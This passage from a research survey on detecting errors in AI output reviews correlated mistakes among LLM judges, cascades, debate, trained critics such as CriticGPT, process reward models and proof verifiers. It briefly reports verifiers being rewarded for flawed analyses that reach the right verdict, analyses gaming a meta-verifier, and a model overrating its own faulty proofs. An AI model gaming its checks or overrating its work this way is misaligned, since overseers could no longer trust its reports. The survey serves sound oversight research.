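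Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of judges from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature had almost no effect on the correlation, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 0.456. Removing a single judge improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases.

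Better aggregation methods closed little of the gap to independent voting. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and another weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which uses the correlations between judges to choose weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

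These are short classification questions on which people often disagree, and Kohli chose equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 had high disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. Simulated panels of ten people had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' low number of effective votes, because the nine models had only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The larger uncertainty is whether the figure holds for long proofs or programs, where a judge has many places to look and two judges may notice different faults.

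### Shared errors across many models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

When two models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. On one leaderboard they did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random wrong choices, and on another 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this agreement, since two accurate models that correctly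 answer a mislabelled question are both marked wrong.

The shared errors also distorted grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, particularly those from the same company.

The models in a large panel can all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of them predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%.

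Pairwise statistics can be misleading about how well three detectors work together. Suppose each detector misses two of the same four errors, and each pair has one miss in common. In one case, all three miss the first error, and each of the other errors is missed by only one detector. In another, all three catch the first error, and each of the others is missed by two detectors. Every pairwise statistic is the same in both cases, but flagging an output whenever any detector flags it catches 75% of the errors in the first case and 100% in the second.

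A method that chooses among several models' answers cannot succeed on questions that every model gets wrong. On the mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6%, and choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 94.8%. This limit also depends on the question format. With multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each of 79 graduate science questions correctly, but when the options were removed, there were ten that no model answered correctly. These counts are small, and the difference is perhaps because, with enough models, some will guess the right option. Even when every model is wrong, their answers may differ, and comparing them would then still reveal a problem.

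Pairing models from different families can make their errors less correlated without catching many more of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 open models on true and false statements from five datasets, rather than on mistakes the models had written themselves. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, moving from same-family to cross-family pairs lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation between their errors. The second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

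### Cascades

Cascades exist mainly to save money, and their cheap first stage limits how many errors they catch. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this on natural mistakes in school mathematics. GPT-4o mini caught 88% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but 45% of those from the 14-billion-parameter version, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler.

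On harder problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, missed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that generating a replacement answer for nearly half of all questions defeats the purpose of a cascade. However, their figures imply that about four in five rejections were justified, so most of the replacements were due to the weak generator's errors rather than false alarms.

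They also found that a system cannot measure its own missed errors. When they repeatedly retrained the small model, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed at about 3%, while the rate measured against the answer key was between 14% and 32%.

Adding an expensive second stage doesn't always improve accuracy much. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used Jev, a cheap classifier, to check claims against retrieved documents, and sent the 30% of claims that most needed a second look to a frontier model. The two stages together cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and were 0.8 points more accurate (95% interval −3.4 to 4.9). The share of unsupported claims accepted fell from 23.2% to 19.2%, which is a more useful gain for a detector, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of two tests.

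Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked how three language models had judged 84 items on which Jev made its most confident errors in rating essays, dialogues and other texts. The models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. A cascade keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends only the others to a second stage, but the second stage would rarely have corrected these errors anyway. With low-priced language models as the second stage, Jev's cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. On seven of nine test sets, however, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost. Many of the ratings were subjective, and human raters had disagreed on most of the confident errors.

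Some cascades instead put an answer through several checks and return it only if every check accepts it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how correlation between the checks affects the result. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks are right. If their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 95.3%, because wrong answers that pass the early checks are more likely than other wrong answers to pass the later ones.

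If the checks also reject some correct answers, more checks can make the result worse. In one of Han's examples, the share of remaining answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20, because hard-to-detect errors outlast most of the correct answers. Han calculated these figures rather than measuring them on real models.

A first stage that uses little compute is safest when it is good at catching the errors that matter for the task. On one dataset, *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) sent only 10% of inputs to a detector that uses more compute and kept most of that detector's accuracy. The first-stage score is weak on reasoning errors, so the same arrangement would be a poor choice for checking proofs.

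### Debate as a detection method

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a form of debate in which several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers over several rounds and then take a majority vote. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses debate to detect errors: the debaters argue for opposite verdicts on a response, and a judge picks a side. The debaters can quote the task's requirements, and the system marks which quotations match word for word, so the judge can discount invented evidence.

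An argument may point out a fault that the judge would have missed. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which debate exposed factual errors that a single model would have repeated, and others in which debate led the models to agree on a wrong answer. Once models have read one another's answers, their votes are no longer independent, so Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to trust their agreement.

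*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) asks whether debate's gains come from the arguments or only from pooling several answers. Extra rounds can also entrench an early mistake. A final majority vote may overrule a correct minority, and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) warns that a judge model added to prevent this is likely to share the majority's blind spots. Debate should therefore have to outperform a vote taken among the same models before any discussion, given the same amount of computation.

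### Where combining models helps

A panel usually beats its average member, even if it doesn't beat its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their panel scored 72.0%. Kohli also cites earlier work in which panels of small, varied models did well on six datasets compared with the average judge. This helps teams that lack the labels to identify the best judge, especially since the best judge changes from task to task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench.

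Panels also do better when their members are about equally good. Chen tested 455 groups of three models and found that on hard questions, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen grouped models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

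Using a verifier from a different model family seems most useful when the verifier would otherwise resemble the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that they are often better at verifying answers from another family than their own or those of models in the same family. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found a much smaller family effect, which is compatible with this because neither model in that study had written the statements it judged.

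The largest gain comes from weighting. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open judges and reward models (models trained to score replies) in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one in four steps:

1. Convert each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes.
2. Discard the least useful verifiers.
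3. Estimate the others' accuracy from how often they agree, using correct labels for only 1% of the test data.
4. Combine the votes with weights based on those estimates, and pick the answer most likely to be right.

| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote among the 100 answers | 72.2% |
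| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver's success is consistent with Kohli's negative result. The accuracy of Weaver's verifiers varied by as much as 37.5 points, so much of its gain could come from ignoring the bad ones. Kohli's judges all scored between 64% and 72% on MNLI, which left little room for weighting to help. But in Weaver, using several verifiers beat using only the best one by up to 8.5 points. The gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added more verifiers, which they attribute to correlated errors on hard questions.

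Weaver selects answers and doesn't flag errors, so its 87.7% doesn't measure recall. If all 100 answers are wrong, it still returns one of them without warning.

### Testing a second detector before paying for it

A second detector's overall accuracy says little about what it will add. The useful figures are its recall on the errors that the first detector missed, c, and its false alarm rate on the correct outputs that the first left unflagged, g. If the first detector has recall r and false alarm rate f, flagging when either does gives

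combined recall = r + (1 − r) × c

combined false alarm rate = f + (1 − f) × g

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the first detector catches 30 of them. If the second detector catches 60% of the errors the first missed (c) and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs the first passed (g), it catches 12 more errors and adds about 86 false alarms, so 12% of its extra flags are correct. If c is only 20%, it catches just four more errors with the same number of false alarms. Lowering the first detector's threshold until it raises the same number of extra flags takes almost no extra computation, so the second detector should also have to catch more errors than that would.

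The test should use the generator's natural mistakes, as Han also advises, because two detectors may both find synthetic errors easily and still miss the same natural ones. It also needs enough missed errors to give a precise estimate, since catching 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

When the plan is to run the same verifier more than once, two verdicts on each known error are enough for a first estimate. Let s₁ be the share of errors that one check accepts and s₂ the share that both checks accept. Han's estimate of the correlation is

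ρ = (s₂ − s₁²) / (s₁ × (1 − s₁))

If two checks each accept 30% of errors and both accept the same 15%, the correlation between them is 0.29, and adding more checks will help much less than it would if the checks were independent.

For a larger panel, Chen recommends counting the failures that all the models share before building anything. In error detection, these are the errors that every candidate misses. If five detectors all miss the same 15 of 100 errors, no rule that requires at least one flag can exceed 85% recall on that sample. A team that compares models' answers instead of asking for verdicts should count how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides that count by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong, and compares the result with chance.

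Some errors that detectors share can be found without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives two detectors a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both detectors accept both statements, they must have made the same error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset. It misses every case where both detectors accept the false statement and reject the true one, so finding no contradictions does not show that the detectors err independently.

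## Training a critic or verifier

A prompted model can only use the checking ability it gained from general training. A team can also train a model specifically to check answers, using examples with known faults. These faults may be synthetic errors or natural mistakes, and the difference affects what the detector learns as well as how researchers test it.

### What each design learns from

| Design | Training data | Output |
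|---|---|---|
| Classifier on whole answers | Answers labelled right or wrong | The probability that the answer is right |
| Process reward model | Solutions with a label for each step | A score for each step |
| Verifier that reasons first | Answers with a correct verdict or grade | A written analysis, then a verdict |
| Critic | Example critiques, or ratings of critiques | Descriptions of the faults it finds |

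A classifier on whole answers has the cheapest labels, since an answer key can supply them.

A process reward model also locates the error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines the task using prefixes, each consisting of the solution up to and including a given step. A prefix is labeled 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, so every label after the first 1 is also 1. For the model's three-step solution to the train journey problem, which has a mistake in the third step, the labels are 0, 0 and 1. The process reward model estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and the first estimate above a chosen threshold gives the location. Estimates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 would point to step 3.

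To avoid labelling each step by hand, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains its model on labels for whole answers, from which the model must learn which step is wrong.

A verifier that reasons before giving its verdict is usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward depends on the verdict, so nobody has to write out the correct analysis, but training can also reward a bad analysis that happens to end in the right verdict.

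Critics are harder to reward automatically because a critique could mention many different faults and describe each one in many ways. Training therefore relies on people or another model to write or rate critiques.

### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques that people had written. The critiques were mainly of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

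People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The critiques helped with natural mistakes in model-written summaries and with summaries that people had written to be misleading.

Saunders and colleagues compared how well models judged whether a summary was flawed with how well they critiqued it. The results suggested that the models recognised some flaws they did not describe. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that the gap between recognising and describing flaws narrowed as models grew.

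### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran the main test of whether training on synthetic errors helps with natural ones. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training data came from this process:

1. A contractor added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and described it as if they had found it in a code review.
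2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compared three model-written critiques with one made from their own bug description, and rated each from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including whether it identified the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

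The second step made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though the researchers did not strictly enforce it. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, so the alterations left no obvious traces.

In one review, CriticGPT found a real security hole but also raised a needless objection, which is its main weakness. A user had asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named folder would pass the check. It then objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything else.

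McAleese and colleagues used two test sets, one of bugs that contractors had inserted and one of ChatGPT's natural mistakes. The natural mistakes came from answers that a contractor had already given a low score and a clear explanation.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. A rough extrapolation suggested that matching CriticGPT on this set just by using a larger model would take about 30 times as much pre-training computation.

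On the natural mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller on natural mistakes, but this doesn't show that it was much worse at finding them. People had already caught every bug in the natural set, so these bugs were easier for human reviewers, and they were also less severe on average. Neither set included natural bugs that nobody had noticed.

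### What the inserted bugs contributed

Two further comparisons are relevant to whether the inserted bugs helped. The first compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on the natural mistakes, even without any search over possible critiques, so training on mostly synthetic errors transferred to natural ones. But the baseline had not trained on critiques of natural mistakes, so the comparison shows that training a critic helps but doesn't show that inserted bugs are the best data for training one.

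The second comparison used critics trained only on critiques of code without inserted bugs. They did much worse on both test sets. GPT-4 rather than people scored this experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was poor ratings. A contractor who knows exactly what is wrong with a program can easily judge whether a critique found it. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and many of the programs had no serious fault to find. If this explanation is right, inserted bugs helped by making the ratings more reliable, and natural mistakes with equally good descriptions might have worked as well or better.

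Training on inserted bugs also had a drawback. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT's reviews of natural mistakes could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT, which had much more training. CriticGPT had become more cautious and had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

A search procedure made up for this. It forces the model to quote another passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. Of the 28 critiques this produces, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

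reward model's score + w × number of passages quoted

A larger weight w favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints. With this search, CriticGPT's critiques were more comprehensive than ChatGPT's on both test sets.

Two other experiments tested critics on natural mistakes, with different results. In one, CriticGPT reviewed many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not code. When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the rating was that low only 6% of the time. If 6% is close to the base rate, CriticGPT's precision was about four times chance, but reviewers found no serious fault in about three-quarters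 of the answers it flagged. Reading the critique may also have made some reviewers harsher.

In the other experiment, contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had drawn many samples to find solutions that passed, but gave the critic only one attempt at each, which may be why it could not find the bugs.

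The code in these experiments was usually short, and CriticGPT could read it but not run it, unlike OpenAI's later code reviewer.

### People working with a critic

Critic models report bugs that don't exist. In the CriticGPT experiments, model-written critiques contained many more false or trivial complaints than human-written ones did. Training made such complaints less common than in ChatGPT's critiques, but their rate was still high.

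A person can filter out some of these complaints. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. On natural mistakes, these teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote reviews that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of people working alone. The teams made false and trivial complaints less often than CriticGPT but more often than people working alone. CriticGPT alone did not match the teams' combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy at any setting of the search weight.

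These contractors knew how to program, but reviewers who don't know the subject may find it much harder to use a model's help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They told participants that the answers were correct most of the time. Each participant gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's response, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

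The research questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without reading it would have been right 75% of the time.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One reason may be that the research questions were often unhelpful. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

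In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could question it and 73% for people who also read its arguments for both possible answers.

Neither experiment used a trained critic, and the help came from the same model that made the mistake. A good critic identifies a specific fault, and checking that fault is easier for a reviewer than searching for evidence against the answer. But if the critic misses the fault, the reviewer may take the lack of criticism as evidence that the answer is right. Tests of human-critic teams should therefore report how often people accept wrong answers when the critic misses the error, and compare the team's accuracy with the accuracy of always accepting the model's answer.

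### Process reward models on unfamiliar solutions

*ProcessBench* tested whether process reward models work on solutions unlike those they were trained on. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from school mathematics to olympiads. The mistakes are natural, and at least three experts agreed on each label. The scores below are the benchmark's own version of F1.

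| Detector | School mathematics | Hardest olympiad set | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B, process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, prompted | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

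The publicly available process reward models did reasonably well at best on school mathematics, and badly on harder problems. Every detector scored lower on the harder problems, but the Skywork model's score fell by 50 points, compared with 24 for a model of the same size trained on human labels. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose Skywork's threshold to maximise its score on school mathematics.

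Math-Shepherd learned from automatic labels like those Zhang and colleagues tested, which are based on how often continuing from a step leads to the right answer. *ProcessBench* gives two reasons why such labels might fail on unfamiliar solutions. First, the labels depend on the model that continues the solution. A strong model might recover from a wrong step, for example, and make it look correct. Second, solutions can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Among solutions with correct answers, experts found faulty steps in 3.5% of those for school mathematics but 51.8% of those in the hardest set.

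Training on human labels raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on natural mistakes from 19.9, when it was only prompted, to 56.5. The labels came from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people had marked each step. The verifier therefore learned from another model's natural mistakes, and this helped it find mistakes in solutions by 12 other models. To train it, the researchers replaced the part of the network that predicts the next token with one that classifies each step as right or wrong.

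Even so, the trained model scored far below o1-mini, a prompted reasoning model from 2024. The main advantage of a small process reward model is that it uses less compute, since it can score every step without generating text.

Later work has reduced the need for labels but not removed it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a verifier without step labels and improved on a prompted model by 8 to 14 points on the four ProcessBench sets. On the hardest set, the share of wrong solutions in which it identified the first error was 15 percentage points higher. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, however, a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly, and the best overall result came from a model with a lot of additional step-by-step supervision.

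Other designs give the verifier more information. Before labelling each step, *GPRM* (2026) writes an analysis of whether the step is correct in itself, whether it still serves the original problem and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. Because the analysis covers later steps, this method suits finished solutions. To judge a step in an unfinished solution, the system first has to generate the rest.

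Most process reward models are trained only on mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, collected 3,595 solutions by 15 models to science and logic problems and had people label the first error. Existing process reward models were much worse at finding errors in these solutions than in mathematics. They tended to miss errors, while prompted general models tended to report errors that were not there.

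The types of error may explain some of the drop. Only 9% of the errors that Sun and colleagues labelled were miscalculations, while 65% were conclusions that did not follow from the information given. For the models that output scores, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each subject, so a badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the main reason these models did poorly.

### Verifiers for proofs

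A proof verifier has to judge the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one to write an analysis of a proof before grading the proof. They collected 17,503 math contest problems and had a DeepSeek model write the proofs, so the errors in the training data were natural mistakes. Experts then graded a sample of the proofs. A complete proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.

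If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

This reward depends only on the grade, so a verifier could receive the full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly while citing a fault that doesn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. They trained it on expert ratings of some of the verifier's analyses, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

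The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced these scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of the increase may come from analyses that score higher without being better.

DeepSeek's proof-writing model also learned to grade its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. The new reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. With a worthless proof, the model scores 0 if it calls the proof complete and 0.24 if it correctly describes what is wrong. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

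As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to label. The researchers replaced the experts with repeated checks:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade hold up, the proof receives that grade. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof is labelled complete.
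4. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, and they used no human labels in the last two rounds of training. But if every analysis misses the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

With many rounds of checking and revision, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed 64 separate checks. On problems it did not fully solve, the model could usually identify the genuine faults in its own proofs. This is a good sign for detecting on-policy errors, but Shao and colleagues do not report recall or a false alarm rate.

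### Learning from reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to train on a model's own errors without having people describe them. A model often can't find the flaw in its solution, but it can when it sees a correct solution next to it, because it then only has to compare the two. The method uses this difference:

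1. The generator attempts a problem that has a reference solution.
2. The verifier, which is a copy of the same model, writes feedback on the attempt without seeing the reference.
3. A second copy, the teacher, sees the reference. At each point in the verifier's feedback, it supplies the probabilities it would give to the next token.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

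After training, the verifier works without references. In the second step, the verifier writes its own feedback and learns from the teacher's corrections. When the researchers instead trained it to copy feedback written by the teacher, it did not improve. They suggest that a verifier trained this way goes wrong once its feedback departs from what the teacher would have written. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly.

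The experiments measured how often Qwen3-8B solved a problem when it could revise its answer using the verifier's feedback. The table gives results for science questions that the model had solved in none of its earlier attempts, or in fewer than 20% of them.

| Method | Never solved before | Solved less than 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
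| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

These are large gains on natural mistakes, and the untrained verifier produced almost no gain. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On problems the model had sometimes solved, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems it had never solved, accuracy roughly doubled, but only to 5.5%.

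Accuracy after revision depends on both detecting and correcting errors, so Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier's verdicts and feedback separately and found that training improved both. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of answers, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct. To test the feedback, the researchers took every verdict from the answer key and changed only the comments. On problems that the model sometimes solved, the untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the answer seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points.

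The method needs training problems with known solutions. The test problems came from the same collections as the training problems, though the researchers removed near-duplicates in mathematics. They did not test whether a verifier trained on mathematics finds errors in code or essays.

### Which errors to train on

Inserted errors have exact labels, and a program can produce as many as needed. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, took unusual care to make inserted errors realistic. They start with a chain of logical steps that a program has verified. They corrupt one step, confirm that the new step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and recalculate everything after it, so that the error spreads through the solution as a real one would. A model then translates the chain into ordinary language.

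Training on 5,000 of these examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 10.0, and training on 20,000 raised it to 19.2. Training on synthetic logic errors therefore helped the model find natural mistakes in mathematics, but its score was still poor. It is unclear how much of the remaining weakness comes from the change of subject and how much from the errors being synthetic. The verifier did better on logic problems, where its choices among eight solutions had an average accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 52.8% for the untrained model.

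Testing a verifier on the same kind of synthetic errors it was trained on can be misleading, as a medical example shows. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to check explanations of a patient's predicted risk. GPT-4o mini created the errors by corrupting individual steps, for instance by changing a date or adding a claim that was not in the patient's record. The verifier had an AUROC of 0.978 on new errors of this kind.

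To test the verifier on natural mistakes, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write ten explanations for each of 300 patients. The verifier ranked each patient's explanations, and another model judged whether their reasoning was consistent with the evidence. The explanations ranked last passed 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. Pass rates showed little pattern across the other nine ranks. Pooled over all patients, the published pass rates imply an AUROC of about 0.54 for the ranking, barely better than chance. The true figure could be higher, because the judge was a model and may have penalized different faults from the ones the verifier had learned to detect. Li and colleagues describe their verifier as a preliminary screening tool.

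Even a close match between synthetic and natural errors may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the synthetic errors covered nearly all of the mistakes the models made in multiplication, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves.

Natural mistakes from other models avoid some of these problems, as the gain from PRM800K suggests, and they are becoming easier to label. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label every step of 10,634 natural-language proofs. Claude had made the errors in them on its own. With the same training budget, verifiers trained on these labels beat verifiers trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks. Some of the gain may have come from the data containing more proofs than PRM800K, and one model's mistakes may not cover everything a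 verifier needs to find.

On-policy errors most closely match the errors a detector will face, and Wu and Raghunathan's results show that training on them can work very well. They are also the hardest to label, because a model often can't recognise its own mistakes unaided. The successful methods add information the generator did not have, such as a reference solution, an answer key or the combined result of many checks. *Trust, But Verify* uses an answer key to reward a model both for solving problems and for judging its own solutions in the same training run.

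Training a model to judge its own solutions can require a lot of computation. If a model writes 8 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and judges each solution 4 times, training has to process 40,000 outputs instead of 8,000. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids this increase by having the model write its solution and its verdict together.

On-policy errors also become outdated whenever the generator changes, which is why Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier on new proofs in each round. A team with reference solutions or reliable tests can do the same. Without them, other models' natural mistakes are a reasonable starting point, and inserted errors can cover types that are rare or that annotators can't agree on. The team should then measure recall separately for each type of natural mistake, because a verifier may learn to ignore types missing from its training data, as CriticGPT did.

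## Checking with code, tools and formal proof

A trained verifier is also a model, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the model whose answer it checks. Running a program, doing a calculation or checking a formal proof provides a different kind of evidence, because the result doesn't depend on how plausible the answer sounds. For example, nine models might agree that a train leaving at 14:40 arrives 95 minutes later at 16:05, but adding the minutes gives 16:15. A calculation can still be wrong for other reasons, such as someone entering the wrong departure time.

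Outside checks are limited by their narrow scope. Using chemistry databases, Polat and colleagues caught most wrong molecular formulas but few wrong formation energies. Software tests cover only the inputs their writer thought of. So although a failed check is usually strong evidence of an error, a pass may be very weak evidence that the output is correct.

### Self-critique compared with an exact checker

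Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four types:

- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring.** Colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using a fixed number of colours.
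- **Blocksworld.** Plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks into a target pattern.
- **Mystery Blocksworld.** Solve the same kind of planning problem with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

For all four problems, a program can check any proposed solution exactly without knowing a correct one. It evaluates the expression, compares the colours at the two ends of every link, or follows the plan move by move.

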